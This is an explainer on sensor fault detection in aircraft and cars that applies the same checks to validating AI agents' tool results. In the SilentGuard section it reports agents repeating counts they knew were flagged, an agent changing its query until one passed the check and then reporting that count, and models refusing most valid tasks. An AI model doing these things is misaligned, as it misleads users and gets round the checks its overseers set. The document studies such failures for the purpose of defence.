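*v*ₖ = *v*ₖ₋₁ + *T a*ₖ₋₁.

Moving everything to one side gives a parity equation, whose value should be zero when the sensors are working:

*r*ₖ = *v*ₖ − *v*ₖ₋₁ − *T a*ₖ₋₁.

A parity equation can also relate readings taken at the same moment. Three accelerometers at right angles to each other measure acceleration in every direction, so their readings can be used to calculate the reading of a fourth one mounted at an angle.

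Chow describes two other ways to get a residual from the relation between speed and acceleration. One is to start from a single speed reading and then update the prediction using only the accelerometer:

*v̂*ₖ₊₁ = *v̂*ₖ + *T a*ₖ, with *r*ₖ = *v*ₖ − *v̂*ₖ.

This is an open-loop prediction, because later speed readings don't correct it. The other way is to use an observer, which adds part of each residual to the next prediction:

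*v̂*ₖ₊₁ = *v̂*ₖ + *T a*ₖ + *h r*ₖ.

The gain *h*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the speed sensor corrects the prediction. The three residuals respond very differently to the same fault. The table assumes one reading per second, a gain of 0.1 and no noise.

| Residual | Speed sensor suddenly reads 10 m/s too high | Accelerometer suddenly reads 0.1 m/s² too high |
|---|---|---|
| Parity equation | 10 for one reading, then 0 | Constant at −0.1 |
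| Open-loop prediction | Constant at 10 | Grows steadily, to −6 after a minute |
| Observer | 10 at first, 3.5 after ten seconds, then towards 0 | Settles at −1 |

The parity equation gives the system only one chance to detect the speed fault, because afterwards both *v*ₖ and *v*ₖ₋₁ contain the same error. The open-loop prediction keeps showing the fault, but it also accumulates every small error in the accelerometer, so the system must restart it periodically. Chow reports that a version with restarts worked well for detecting accelerometer failures on aircraft.

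The observer doesn't need restarting, but its estimate gradually absorbs the faulty sensor's error. After a sudden error *b* in the speed reading, the residual *n* readings later is (1 − *h*)ⁿ*b*. A smaller gain *h* keeps the fault visible for longer but lets more accelerometer error build up.

Observers for whole machines use the same idea with several quantities at once:

*x̂*ₖ₊₁ = *A x̂*ₖ + *B u*ₖ + *K r*ₖ, with *r*ₖ = *y*ₖ − *C x̂*ₖ.

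The estimated state *x̂* might list an aircraft's speed, pitch angle and pitch rate. The list *u* contains the commands to the actuators, and *y* contains the sensor readings. The matrix *A* describes how the state changes by itself, *B* how the commands change it, and *C* which readings the state should produce. The matrix *K* has the same function as the gain *h*. A Kalman filter is an observer that calculates its gain from the expected amount of noise. Isermann's *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2004), an overview of the field, reports that parity equations are easier to design than one common type of observer and give about the same results.

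### Deciding when a residual is too large

The simplest test raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a fixed threshold. It looks at each reading separately, so it can ignore a small error that lasts for hours. A cumulative-sum test adds up the evidence instead:

*S*ₖ = max(0, *S*ₖ₋₁ + *r*ₖ − *c*), starting from *S*₀ = 0.

The test subtracts a small allowance *c* each time so that ordinary noise doesn't build up. It raises an alarm when the sum *S* exceeds a limit *H*. It uses a second sum in the same way for negative residuals.

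Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and is independent between readings. A fixed threshold of 4 then gives a false alarm about once in 32,000 healthy readings. A cumulative-sum test with *c* = 0.5 and *H* = 8.5 has about the same false-alarm rate. If a fault shifts the residual by 1, the fixed threshold detects it after about 740 readings on average, and the cumulative-sum test after about 17.

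The fixed threshold is better for large, sudden faults. If the residual shifts by 6, the threshold nearly always raises an alarm at the first reading, but the cumulative sum usually needs two. If the shift lasts for only one reading, as with the speed fault in the parity equation, the cumulative sum will usually miss it. Running both tests covers both kinds of fault but raises more false alarms.

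### Identifying the faulty sensor

A single residual doesn't show which measurement to reject. If the system calculates several residuals, each leaving out a different sensor, the pattern of large and small residuals can show which sensor is faulty.

Isermann gives an example from a valve that controls the air pressure in an aircraft cabin. One electric motor moves the valve's flap and a second motor is on standby, so the system needs to know when the first has failed. Sensors measure the motor's voltage *U*, current *I* and speed *ω*, as well as the positions of the motor shaft and the flap. The first residual compares the voltage with the value that the current and speed imply:

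*r*₁ = *U* − *RI* − *k*ω,

where *R* is the electrical resistance and *k* relates the motor's speed to the voltage it generates as it turns. The second residual compares the current with the force needed to move the flap. The third compares the voltage with that force and the speed, without using the measured current. The fourth compares the flap's position with the position of the motor shaft, which turns 2,500 times for each turn of the flap.

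| Sensor with a constant error | *r*₁ | *r*₂ | *r*₃ | *r*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | Changes | No change | Changes | No change |
| Current | Changes | Changes | No change | No change |
| Flap position | No change | Changes | Changes | Changes |

Each row is different, so the pattern identifies the failed sensor. The method assumes that the shaft position is correct, and the motor's electronics check that separately. After detecting that the flap sensor has failed, the system can use the shaft position to control the flap.

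Some faults produce the same pattern. A constant error in the speed sensor would change *r*₁ and *r*₃, just as a voltage error does, because *r*₂ depends mainly on changes in speed. Damage to the motor can also look like a sensor fault. Isermann's colleagues therefore had the computer also estimate the motor's resistance and friction. With eight symptoms in total, they could distinguish ten faults. The calculation took about 8 milliseconds on a small processor.

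Chow describes a general version of this logic. If only one component has failed, every component in a relation that still holds must be working, and the faulty one must appear in every relation that doesn't hold. But the relations may fail at different times. In one of Chow's examples, a sensor fault breaks one relation a step before another, so a system that decided after the first step would wrongly identify an actuator as the faulty component.

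Identifying a faulty sensor can be easier than noticing the fault. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) also includes a test on simulated data from a jet engine. The researchers predicted the reading of each of 14 sensors from the other 13 and four operating conditions. Their method raised an alarm on only 36.9% of the readings with a fault, but when it did, it named the right sensor 89.4% of the time. The detection rate is low partly because the researchers counted slow drifts as faults from their first tiny change.

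### A calculated angle of attack for the 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers have been slower to use calculated values than extra sensors, partly because the reliability of calculated values is harder to prove. Hu and Seiler explain that engineers can assess a system of duplicate sensors from the known failure rates of its parts. With analytical redundancy, engineers also have to show how often the detection algorithm will be wrong.

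The Boeing 737-10, the largest version of the MAX, calculates an angle of attack from five other quantities and constantly compares it with the readings from its two vanes, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing 737-10 Safety Changes Unveiled As Flight Tests Ramp Up*. European regulators had asked for such a system as a condition of the MAX's return to service. Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026) reports that the FAA certified the aircraft on 20 October 2026.

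Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) instead describes five monitors that check whether each vane behaves as it should, and explains three situations they cover:

- As the nose lifts at take-off, the vane should briefly turn to a high angle.
- Once the aircraft has gained enough speed, the vane should read close to zero.
- If a bird hits the vane, it may turn to a very high angle and its anti-ice heater may lose current.

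If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or replaces it with a default value, and the pilots see a message naming the left or right vane. Identifying the faulty vane is a big improvement on the difference check in the redesigned MCAS. The miscalibrated Lion Air vane would probably have failed the second check. Checking the heater current is especially useful after a bird strike, because it can reveal physical damage even when the circuit that measures the angle still works.

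Test pilots simulated failures during flights, and Boeing says the monitors detected them every time. Its engineers also searched several million flight records from the 737 NG and MAX, and concluded that the monitors would have detected every angle-of-attack failure they found. Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) reports 976 test flights in the programme, though these also tested brakes, landing gear and other systems.

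This is good evidence that the monitors detect known kinds of failure, but weaker evidence about new ones. Boeing's account also omits detection times and how often the monitors reject a healthy vane. Airline service should provide much more data. According to the Federal Register (2025), US law requires a synthetic angle-of-attack system or an equivalent on new MAX aircraft from one year after the 737-10's certification, and on every MAX that flies from three years after it.

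### Faults that a residual can hide

You can't tell from a residual alone whether the sensor or the model is wrong. If the model is usually wrong by up to 5 units, the threshold has to be higher than that, and the test will miss most smaller faults. *Fault Detection under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a test of a fault detector on a simulated wind farm, with thresholds set to allow for errors in a simplified model. The detector raised false alarms only about 0.08% of the time but missed three of nine faults. One of the three, in a generator's speed reading, stayed within the residual's normal variation.

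Slow drift is particularly hard for an observer to detect. If a speed sensor's error grows by *d* at each reading, the observer keeps correcting its prediction towards the wrong value, and the residual settles at *d*/*h*, where *h* is the observer's gain. With one reading per second, a gain of 0.1 and a drift of 0.01 m/s per reading, the residual never exceeds 0.1 m/s, but after an hour the sensor is wrong by 36 m/s. An open-loop prediction would show this drift only if the accelerometer were accurate enough over the same hour. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by changing a reading slowly.

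The effect of a sudden fault on the residual can fade too. In *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control System*, Bueno, Chow and colleagues simulated sensor faults on an F-8, a fighter jet that NASA used for research. When the angle-of-attack sensor suddenly developed a constant error, the effect on the residual began to shrink immediately. A similar error in the pitch-rate sensor had a lasting effect. The difference came from the aircraft's dynamics and the filter, so a designer has to check each sensor separately.

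Feedback control can also hide a fault, as in the cruise control example, where the car settles at 110 km/h while its sensor reads 100. A model of the car could reveal the fault, because air resistance rises with the square of speed and the engine overcomes 21% more of it at 110 than at 100. But driving at 100 into a 10 km/h headwind produces the same extra resistance. The system needs another measurement, such as the car's speed from satellite navigation, to tell a faulty sensor from a headwind.

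### False alarms and missed faults

A higher threshold can cause missed or late detections, and the size of the effect depends on the size of the fault. In the F-8 simulations, a higher threshold greatly reduced false alarms and delayed the detection of large faults by only a couple of time steps. The threshold had a much greater effect on the detection of small faults, some of which took far longer to detect.

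*HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) measured this trade-off for damaged drone blades. Blade damage is not a sensor fault, but the decision is the same. The table shows the false-alarm rate at three levels of detection.

| Share of damage detected | False alarms, researchers' method | False alarms, cumulative-sum test |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.4% | 55.1% |
| 90% | 46.0% | 72.1% |
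| 95% | 69.4% | 85.0% |

Raising detection from 80% to 95% with the researchers' own method more than tripled the false-alarm rate. The cumulative-sum test did worse at every level, so its large advantage in the calculation with ideal noise doesn't carry over to every real signal.

The researchers considered the 20.4% acceptable because missing a damaged blade is worse than a false alarm. The opposite can be true for a spacecraft. *Convolutional Neural Network Design and Evaluation for Real-Time Multivariate Time Series* (2024) prioritizes avoiding false alarms in a detector for stuck attitude sensors, because a false alarm could put the spacecraft into safe mode and interrupt its mission. Missing a fault matters less, since conventional checks will eventually detect its effects.

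Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high if faults are rare. KNKT estimated one vane failure per million flight hours. At that rate, a monitor that wrongly rejected a healthy vane once in 10,000 hours would give pilots about 100 false alarms for every real failure. Pilots might reasonably start to ignore the warning, and each false alarm would also take a working sensor out of use.

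## Plausibility checks in cars

Most sensor checks in cars are plausibility checks, which are simpler than residual tests. They test whether a reading is possible, given its range, its recent history or a few related signals. They need little computing power and no detailed model of the car, but each kind misses some faults.

### Five kinds of check

An electrical range check compares a sensor's voltage with the limits a healthy sensor can produce. An accelerator pedal sensor typically runs on 5 volts but never outputs exactly 0 or 5, so either value suggests a broken or shorted wire. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), which followed reports of Toyotas speeding up on their own, describes a pedal signal that has to stay between about 0.4 and 4.8 volts. The check can miss a partial short, which can change the voltage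 without taking it outside these limits.

A physical range check converts the voltage into a temperature, speed or pressure and tests whether a car could encounter that value. Coolant can't reach 400°C, but −30°C is normal on a cold winter morning, so a sensor that reads −30°C in a hot engine passes the check. Such an error can noticeably affect the engine. In a test shown in NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation Appendix C*, engineers gave the coolant sensor a very high resistance, which normally means extreme cold, and the engine sped up by 2,000 rpm in neutral.

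A rate-of-change check rejects readings that change implausibly fast. Tyres on a dry road can slow a car by roughly 35 km/h per second, so a speed reading that falls from 100 to 0 km/h in a tenth of a second can't be the car's true speed. The check misses slow drift and any error present from the start. It can also reject a correct reading when the measured quantity really does jump. A plausibility filter on a lunar lander once rejected a correct altitude for this reason.

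A stuck-signal check flags a value that stays the same when it should change. For example, it can flag a coolant temperature reading that doesn't rise after a cold start. But once the engine is warm, the thermostat holds the coolant at a nearly steady temperature, so if the sensor sticks at 90°C during a long drive, the check can't detect the fault until the engine cools.

The fifth kind of check compares related signals. Toyota's computer compares the selected gear with the gear ratio it senses and reports a fault if they don't match. This kind of check misses errors from a shared cause that changes both signals consistently.

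### Two sensors in one pedal

In most modern cars, no cable connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle. Two sensors measure the pedal's position, and a computer opens the throttle. In the Jeep system described in the service manual *P2138-Accelerator Pedal Position Sensor 1 / 2 Correlation*, the first sensor's voltage is always twice the second's. Many manufacturers prefer this ratio because it is sensitive to faults and keeps the software simple, according to *EDR accelerator pedal data can be wrong* (2023).

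Suppose the first track rises from 0.8 volts with the pedal released to 4.0 volts with it fully pressed, and the second from 0.4 to 2.0. The computer calculates

*d* = *V*₁ − 2*V*₂,

which should be zero at every pedal position. It allows a tolerance of 0.4 volts. With the pedal half pressed, the tracks read 2.4 and 1.2 volts, and *d* is zero.

If the two signal wires touch, they take the same voltage, say 1.8 volts. Then *d* = 1.8 − 3.6 = −1.8, more than four times the tolerance. Two identical tracks would both read 2.4 volts before and after the short, so the computer would not detect it. The car would still drive normally, but any later fault would affect both tracks equally. If one wire then picked up 4.0 volts from elsewhere, both tracks would read 4.0 and the throttle would open fully.

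Toyota used a third design, in which the tracks rise in parallel, 0.8 volts apart. NASA reports that the computer accepted a gap of 0.8 volts, plus or minus 0.4. The table compares the three designs with the pedal half pressed and a tolerance of 0.4 volts. The partial short leaves 60% of the normal gap between the tracks.

| Design | Healthy readings | Wires fully shorted | Wires partially shorted |
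|---|---|---|---|
| Identical tracks, gap should be 0 | 2.4 and 2.4 | Gap 0, missed | Gap 0, missed |
| Parallel tracks, gap should be 0.8 | 2.0 and 2.8 | Gap 0, detected | Gap 0.48, missed |
| Different slopes, *d* should be 0 | 2.4 and 1.2 | *d* = −1.8, detected | *d* = −0.72, detected |

Pressing the pedal doesn't help the computer detect the partial short when the tracks are parallel, because the gap between them is the same at every position. When the tracks have different slopes, the gap widens as the pedal goes down. The computer still misses the short while the pedal is released, but can detect it once the driver has pressed the pedal about a sixth of the way.

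### The dispute over Toyota's pedal

David Gilbert, a professor of automotive technology, tested this weakness on four Toyotas. In *Toyota Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (Gilbert, 2010), he told a congressional committee that he had joined the two pedal signals through a resistance without the computer detecting it. When he then briefly connected them to the 5-volt supply, the engine went to full throttle and the computer still recorded no fault. He suggested that a short is harder to detect when both signals rise together and the computer checks only voltage limits.

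Toyota's lawyers hired the engineering firm Exponent to respond. In Exponent's *Evaluation of the Gilbert Demonstration* (2010), engineers made cars from five other manufacturers rev in the same way, after adjusting the resistances for some of them, and none of the cars recorded a fault. Four of the five cars had tracks with different slopes. Different slopes can therefore expose a single short between the tracks, but not two faults that happen to produce voltages in the expected ratio.

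Exponent called Gilbert's sequence of faults extraordinarily unlikely. NASA's engineers did find the first fault in a defective pedal, where a tin whisker, a hair-thin crystal of metal, joined the two signals. But they found no sign in real cars of the pair of faults needed to open the throttle wide. They also estimated that about 86% of all possible voltage pairs would trigger a fault code. The U.S. Department of Transportation concluded that sticking pedals and pedals trapped by floor mats were the only known causes of dangerous high-speed acceleration in these cars. Gilbert had found a real gap in the check, but it probably didn't cause the accidents.

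### Waiting before declaring a fault

A car's computer treats a disagreement between two signals as a fault only if it lasts for a set period, called the confirmation time. For Toyota's pedal, this was about half a second.

Suppose the computer checks the pedal 100 times a second, and interference corrupts one reading in 1,000 at random. If a single bad reading triggered a warning, the driver would get a false alarm about every ten seconds. If the computer waited for five bad readings in a row, which takes a twentieth of a second, false alarms would occur about once in 300,000 years. Real interference often comes in bursts, so the computer has to wait longer than a typical burst lasts.

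The drawback is that the car may act on a wrong reading while the computer waits. The E-Gas concept, a German industry design for engine monitoring, therefore distinguishes an "assumed" defect from a "confirmed" one and requires a suitable response to each. For example, the computer could follow whichever track shows less pedal travel until it has confirmed the defect.

Once the computer confirms a fault, the car usually keeps running with reduced power. General Motors' *Intermittent Malfunction Indicator Lamp (MIL) Illuminated, DTC P2138 with Reduced Engine Power* (2017) traces one such case to water in a connector, which made the two pedal signals differ for too long. When one signal fails, Toyota's computer uses the other and opens the throttle no more than about 15 degrees, compared with 90 degrees at full throttle. It also closes the throttle when the driver brakes. If neither signal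 is usable, the engine only idles.

NASA found a serious gap in this fallback. In Camrys up to the 2006 model year, a particular partial short triggered the reduced-power mode correctly. But if the driver then restarted the car and pressed the pedal slowly, the throttle could open fully. Releasing the pedal still closed it, but braking no longer did. The computer had probably widened its accepted range after detecting the fault, so even equal voltages from the two tracks could pass. A fallback has to keep working after a restart if the fault is still there.

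### Monitoring the computer as well

Healthy sensors don't help if the computer miscalculates. The E-Gas concept deals with this by dividing the work into three levels, which nvdungx, in *EGAS Architecture Concept*, a blog post about the specification, describes:

1. The function level does the normal work. In an engine, it reads the pedal, calculates how much turning force (torque) the driver wants and sets the throttle. It also runs the basic checks on sensors.
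2. The function monitoring level checks the inputs and outputs of the first level's software. It can calculate the most torque that the pedal position allows, for instance, and step in if the engine produces more.
3. The controller monitoring level checks the processor itself. An independent part sends it test questions, and can shut down the output without the processor's help if an answer is wrong.

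The monitor should not reuse the code it checks, because it would repeat any mistakes in that code. Suppose a bug makes the first level request 200 newton-metres of torque when the driver has barely touched the pedal and wants 20. A monitor with the same code would also calculate 200 and find no difference. A separate rule that allows at most 50 newton-metres at that pedal position would detect the error.

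Writing the same calculation a second time is not enough either, because the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately and still made some of the same mistakes. A monitor that calculates only an upper limit is simpler, which leaves fewer chances to repeat an error. The E-Gas guidelines also call for simple monitoring functions.

Toyota's fuel cut works similarly. If the pedal is released and the engine still exceeds 2,500 rpm, the computer cuts the fuel, whatever the cause. But this protection depends on a correct pedal reading. If two faults together imitate a pressed pedal, the monitor will treat the extra power as the driver's request.

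### What the safety standards cover

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars, rates a check by its diagnostic coverage. This is the share of a part's dangerous failures that the check detects or controls, with common failures counting more than rare ones. The three classes of coverage are low (60%), medium (90%) and high (99%). *Safety Mechanisms Grouped by Technique References*, by the chip manufacturer Microchip, lists the classes for three sensor checks.

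| Check | Class | Failures missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid range | Low, 60% | 400 |
| Rationality check, against other kinds of signal | Medium, 90% | 100 |
| Correlation between redundant sensors | High, 99% | 10 |

These ratings are guidance, and the manufacturer still has to show that a check works in its own design. If nearly all of a pedal sensor's failures produce readings of 0 or 5 volts, a range check could catch far more than 60% of them. A correlation check could catch far fewer than 99% of failures if the tracks it compares are identical.

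The standard also considers how quickly a system responds to a fault. The fault-tolerant time interval is the time between a fault and the dangerous event it could cause if nothing intervened. Detection, confirmation and response together have to take less time than this, which limits how far a designer can lengthen the confirmation time to avoid false alarms. If a false pedal signal would become dangerous after one second, a confirmation time of 0.5 seconds leaves at most half a second to close the throttle.

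ISO 26262 also asks for an analysis of dependent failures, which include common-cause failures and cases where one part's failure makes another fail. Toyota gave each pedal track its own power and return wires, but the same processor converted both signals into numbers. In one of NASA's tests, electrical noise added to both signals raised the engine speed to 5,000 rpm in neutral. The engineers found no source of noise in the car strong enough to cause this, so the test showed that the two signals shared a weakness, but not that it was likely to cause an accident.

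A sensor can also cause harm without failing. Omnex's *ISO 26262 2018 Overview for Engineers* (2019) points out that ISO 26262 doesn't address how well a normally working system performs. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from the limitations of such systems. If a radar meets its specification but mistakes a metal bridge for a stopped car, automatic braking could cause a crash even though no part is broken. A test for broken tools would miss this error, as well as those of the classifier in Wang and Vemuri's experiment, which sometimes gave wrong labels although nobody had tampered with it.

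### California's rationality rule

Car makers also have to run plausibility checks to limit pollution, because a faulty sensor can make an engine burn too much fuel without making the car dangerous to drive. The California Air Resources Board's *Proposed Regulation Order* contains section 1968.2, the state's rule on diagnostic systems for cars, with proposed amendments. The rule is meant to reduce emissions.

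The regulations call these checks rationality diagnostics. The California Code of Regulations, in a rule for heavy-duty engines, defines one as "verification of the accuracy of the input signal" against all other available information while the signal is in its normal range. A rationality diagnostic therefore does more than look for broken wires and impossible voltages.

For cars, the rule requires checks for broken circuits, out-of-range values and, where feasible, implausible ones. The plausibility check must, where feasible, catch readings that are wrongly high as well as wrongly low. A coolant sensor needs two tests for this, one after a long drive, when a sensor stuck at a low value will fail to read warm, and one after a night outdoors, when a sensor stuck at a high value will read well above the air temperature.

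The rule now matters outside California too, because the Code of Federal Regulations requires vehicles from model year 2027 onwards to meet the state's 2022 diagnostic requirements.

### Which checks work on tool results

Many tools return results in which each field has a declared type, such as a number or a date. A harness can check these fields with ordinary code, much as an engine computer checks a voltage.

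| Check in a car | Counterpart for a tool result | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical range | Every required field is present and has the right type | A wrong value of the right type |
| Physical range | A percentage lies between 0 and 100 | A wrong value within the limits |
| Rate of change | An exchange rate hasn't doubled within a minute | An error that was there from the first call |
| Stuck signal | The data's timestamp is recent enough | Old data with a new timestamp |
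| Agreement with related signals | Two results obey a known relation | An error that preserves the relation |

Tools also need a check on units. A car's designers set the units when they choose the sensor, but a weather service might return 20 or 68 for the same temperature, depending on whether it uses Celsius or Fahrenheit. A range check would accept both numbers, so the tool should return the unit in a separate field that the harness can compare with the unit it expects.

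The rate and stuck-signal checks carry over less well to AI agents. An engine can't cool by 50 degrees in a second, but a customer's address can change completely between two calls. A birth date should never change, so a constant value isn't suspicious. Checking a timestamp is usually a better way to detect stale data than waiting to see whether the value changes.

Several of the silent faults that misled agents would pass these simple checks. The $32,000 that one agent reported instead of $48,750 is a reasonable revenue figure in the right currency, and "blockchain" is a valid entry in a list of interests. Detecting such faults requires checking the value against other information. In a car, many readings are related by mechanics. For example, engine speed and wheel speed have a fixed ratio in a given gear when the transmission is not slipping. No physical law relates a customer's interests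 to the rest of a database, so a designer has to find a relation in the data or the task.

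## Checking tool results against relations that must hold

A harness can test whether the counts a tool returns fit together. For example, every sample in a catalogue either passed quality control or didn't, so the counts for the two groups must add up to the total. Dip and colleagues found silent faults in 11 of 15 public research APIs and built their SilentGuard system (November 2026) around relations of this kind. Testing these relations is the closest equivalent for agents to checking a sensor against a calculated value.

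### The count identity

Suppose an agent asks a catalogue how many tumour samples passed quality control. When the answer arrives, the harness sends two more queries, one for the tumour samples that did not pass and one for all tumour samples. Let *N*(*F*) be the count the API returns for the full filter *F*, let *C* be one condition in that filter, and let *G* be the filter without *C*. If the API applies its filters correctly,

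*N*(*F*) + *N*(*G* and not *C*) = *N*(*G*).

The table uses invented numbers. The catalogue really has 120 tumour samples, of which 45 passed.

| What the API does | Passed | Did not pass | All tumour samples | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the filter correctly | 45 | 75 | 120 | 45 + 75 = 120, accepted |
| Ignores the quality-control filter | 120 | 120 | 120 | 240 against 120, fault detected |
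| Never reports more than 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 against 5, fault detected |
| Adds one to every count | 46 | 76 | 121 | 122 against 121, fault detected |
| Counts "passed with warnings" as "passed" | 60 | 60 | 120 | 60 + 60 = 120, fault missed |

The difference between the two sides is like the residual of a parity equation. Counts contain no noise, so any difference means there is an error, and the harness needs no threshold. If the API ignores a filter, it returns the same number *N* three times, and *N* + *N* equals *N* only when *N* is zero, in which case the answer is right anyway.

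All three numbers come from the same API, so the check tests only whether the API is consistent with itself. The fault in the last row passes the check because the API misreads the condition the same way both times.

SilentGuard repeats the test for every condition in the filter, which takes two extra queries per condition. Testing one condition at random uses fewer queries but caught an ignored field in only 33.3% of cases, compared with 83.3% for testing them all. In the other 16.7%, ignoring the field did not change the count.

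If a tool returns a list, the harness can test whether every record meets the filter and whether any record appears twice. It can also change a filter's value and check whether the count changes, a test that exposed 26 of 28 ignored filters in real APIs. Most simply, it can compare the parameter names in a request with the API's published list and reject unknown names before sending it.

Dip and colleagues examined the documentation of 84 operations in 13 public APIs. All 84 allowed the check of parameter names, and 61 allowed at least one of the stronger checks. But only 5 of the 16 operations that look up a single record allowed a stronger check. A tool that returns one customer's interests looks up a single record, so SilentGuard would have little to test there.

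### Metamorphic relations

The idea comes from software testing. Testers often can't tell whether an output is right, because working out the right answer is as hard as running the program. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed running the program again on a related input and checking whether the two outputs are consistent. In one example, a program finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. The path is hard to verify, but if every link works in both directions, the shortest path back must have the same length. If the lengths differ, the program has a bug. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation.

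Chen and colleagues intended the method for software in daily use as well as for testing before release. They warned that the extra runs must not change the live database. SilentGuard's extra queries only read data, so they meet this condition.

*Bug or not Bug?* (2023) points out that a satisfied relation doesn't prove the program is correct. A program that makes the same mistake in both directions would also report equal lengths.

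Database testers already use a version of the count identity. *Constant Optimization Driven Database System Testing* (2025) describes a method that splits a query into three parts, for rows where a condition is true, false or unknown because a value is missing. If ten of the 120 tumour samples had no quality-control result, SilentGuard's two-part version would add 45 and 65, get 110 and wrongly report a fault. The identity held on all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, but that is a small sample. The identity can also fail if someone adds records between the queries.

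### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues tested SilentGuard on 36 counting tasks with a catalogue of 400 synthetic records. The catalogue returned only totals, so agents could not count the records themselves. Six kinds of fault produced wrong totals or broke negated queries, but the catalogue always returned a success status. The table shows how often seven open models gave a wrong count when a fault was present.

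| What the harness or prompt did | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% |
| Urged caution and permitted "cannot be determined", without a check | 73.3% |
| Ran the check and warned the agent | 70.1% |
| Ran the check, warned the agent and permitted "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Ran the check and withheld the number (SilentGuard) | 1.7% |

Three factors explain these differences. The first is evidence that the number is wrong. Dip and colleagues had another model judge each result. When the judge saw only the request and the response, 70.8% of answers were wrong even if the harness blocked every result the judge flagged. When the judge also saw the harness's extra queries, blocking reduced the share of wrong answers to 6.1%.

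Giving the agent evidence of a fault had almost no effect by itself. When the same well-informed judge only advised the agent, 71.2% of answers were wrong. The judge flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault, but agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the flagged runs. The agents had noticed the problem. After a warning, their average stated confidence was 0.43, compared with 1.00 in runs without a fault, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning.

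Second, agents need permission to abstain. The task instructions required them to reply with "count=" and a number, so an agent that gave no number was disobeying. This may be why a warning had little effect until the prompt also allowed "cannot be determined". Even then, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% for the best model to 59% for the worst.

The third part is enforcement, which made the outcome depend much less on the model. If a result fails the check, SilentGuard repeats the request once. If it fails again, the harness removes the number from the response and instructs the agent not to guess. It also rejects any final answer with an unchecked count, and after two rejections it returns "cannot be determined" instead. No model gave wrong answers in more than 3.7% of runs. On tasks without a fault, the models were correct 84.9% of the time with or without SilentGuard.

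Hiding the failed number was important. When a variant accepted only counts that passed the check but left the failed count visible, 8.8% of its answers were wrong. In about half of those cases, the agent had kept changing the query until a different one passed, then reported that query's count.

Three frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, followed a similar pattern. Their wrong answers fell from 70.2% to 0.5% with SilentGuard. A warning was nearly enough for Sol, which still gave a wrong count in 11.3% of runs, but not for Terra (53.9%) or Luna (63.2%). SilentGuard's check was far less useful when the researchers told the models to run it themselves than when it ran as ordinary code. Only 4.5% of answers were wrong, but the models answered just 20.4% of the fault-free tasks correctly, down from 92.1%, probably because they refused most of them.

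### When to withhold and when to warn

A broken count identity normally proves that something went wrong, so withholding the number is reasonable. For many tools, the only available checks are learned from past results, and those checks can be wrong. An order for $600 may be correct even if every order in a sample cost less than $500.

To handle this difference, SilentGuard estimates a rule's false-alarm rate as 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of clean examples on which the rule has held. When a value breaks a rule, SilentGuard withholds the value if the rate is at most 1% and otherwise shows it with a warning. A rule that has held 20 times has an estimated rate of 1/22, or 4.5%, so it can only trigger a warning. A rule needs at least 98 clean examples before it can cause a value to be withheld. SilentGuard treats exact checks as having a rate of zero.

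No learned rule in the tests had more than 52 examples, so in practice the harness withheld results that failed exact checks and only warned about those that failed learned checks. Dip and colleagues also tried withholding results that failed learned checks in 80 longer tasks. Agents completed 32.1% of the tasks this way and 33.5% when the harness only warned. The difference is too small to show that treating the two kinds of check differently matters much, although the reasoning for doing so is sound.

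### Learned contracts

SilentGuard borrowed its learned checks from Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*. Their program reads results from fault-free runs and looks for rules, which they call contracts, that held every time. It looks for several kinds:

- The result repeats a value from the request, such as a flight number.
- A number, such as a price, is always positive.
- A field always contains one of a few known categories.
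- One number can always be calculated from another with the same linear formula.
- One date never comes after another.

Each kind of rule needs a minimum number of examples. A linear formula, for instance, must fit at least four results with three or more different values. If a later result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves the result in place and attaches a note that names the broken rule and lists tools the agent could use instead.

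On ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, these notes raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. Dip and colleagues found that warnings hardly help, but a test by Panthi and Abdelfattah largely resolves the apparent conflict. Agents in that test completed 29 of 114 runs with no warning, 30 with a general warning attached to every result, and 43 when the warning came with the list of tools. In Dip and colleagues' experiment, naming recovery tools in the warning likewise reduced wrong answers from 70.1% to 37.2%. A warning therefore seems to work much better when it gives the agent something else to do, whether using another tool or answering "cannot be determined".

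Learned contracts detect only faults that break a familiar pattern. They flagged 79.6% of the silent faults in an audit on ToolMaze, with false alarms on 1.39% of correct results. When Panthi and Abdelfattah then used faults that were based on real incidents and written by someone who had not seen the contracts, detection fell to about 46%. In tests with one of the two models, the monitor caught 25 of 30 faults that put an impossible or misplaced value in a field, but only 6 of 27 that corrupted plausible text.

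In Dip and colleagues' tests, the contracts did not help detect wrong counts. They raised an alarm in 3.5% of runs with a fault and 6.2% of runs without one. Totals of 45 and 120 are equally ordinary, so comparing them with past totals can't show which is right.

### Hand-written conditions

A designer who knows what a tool should return can write the rules directly. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool a precondition, which must hold before the agent may call it, and a postcondition, which its result must satisfy. If a result fails, the harness discards it and tries another tool. With GPT-5.2, the average success rate on three groups of realistic tasks was 57.0%. It fell to 52.5% without the preconditions and to 46.2% without the postconditions.

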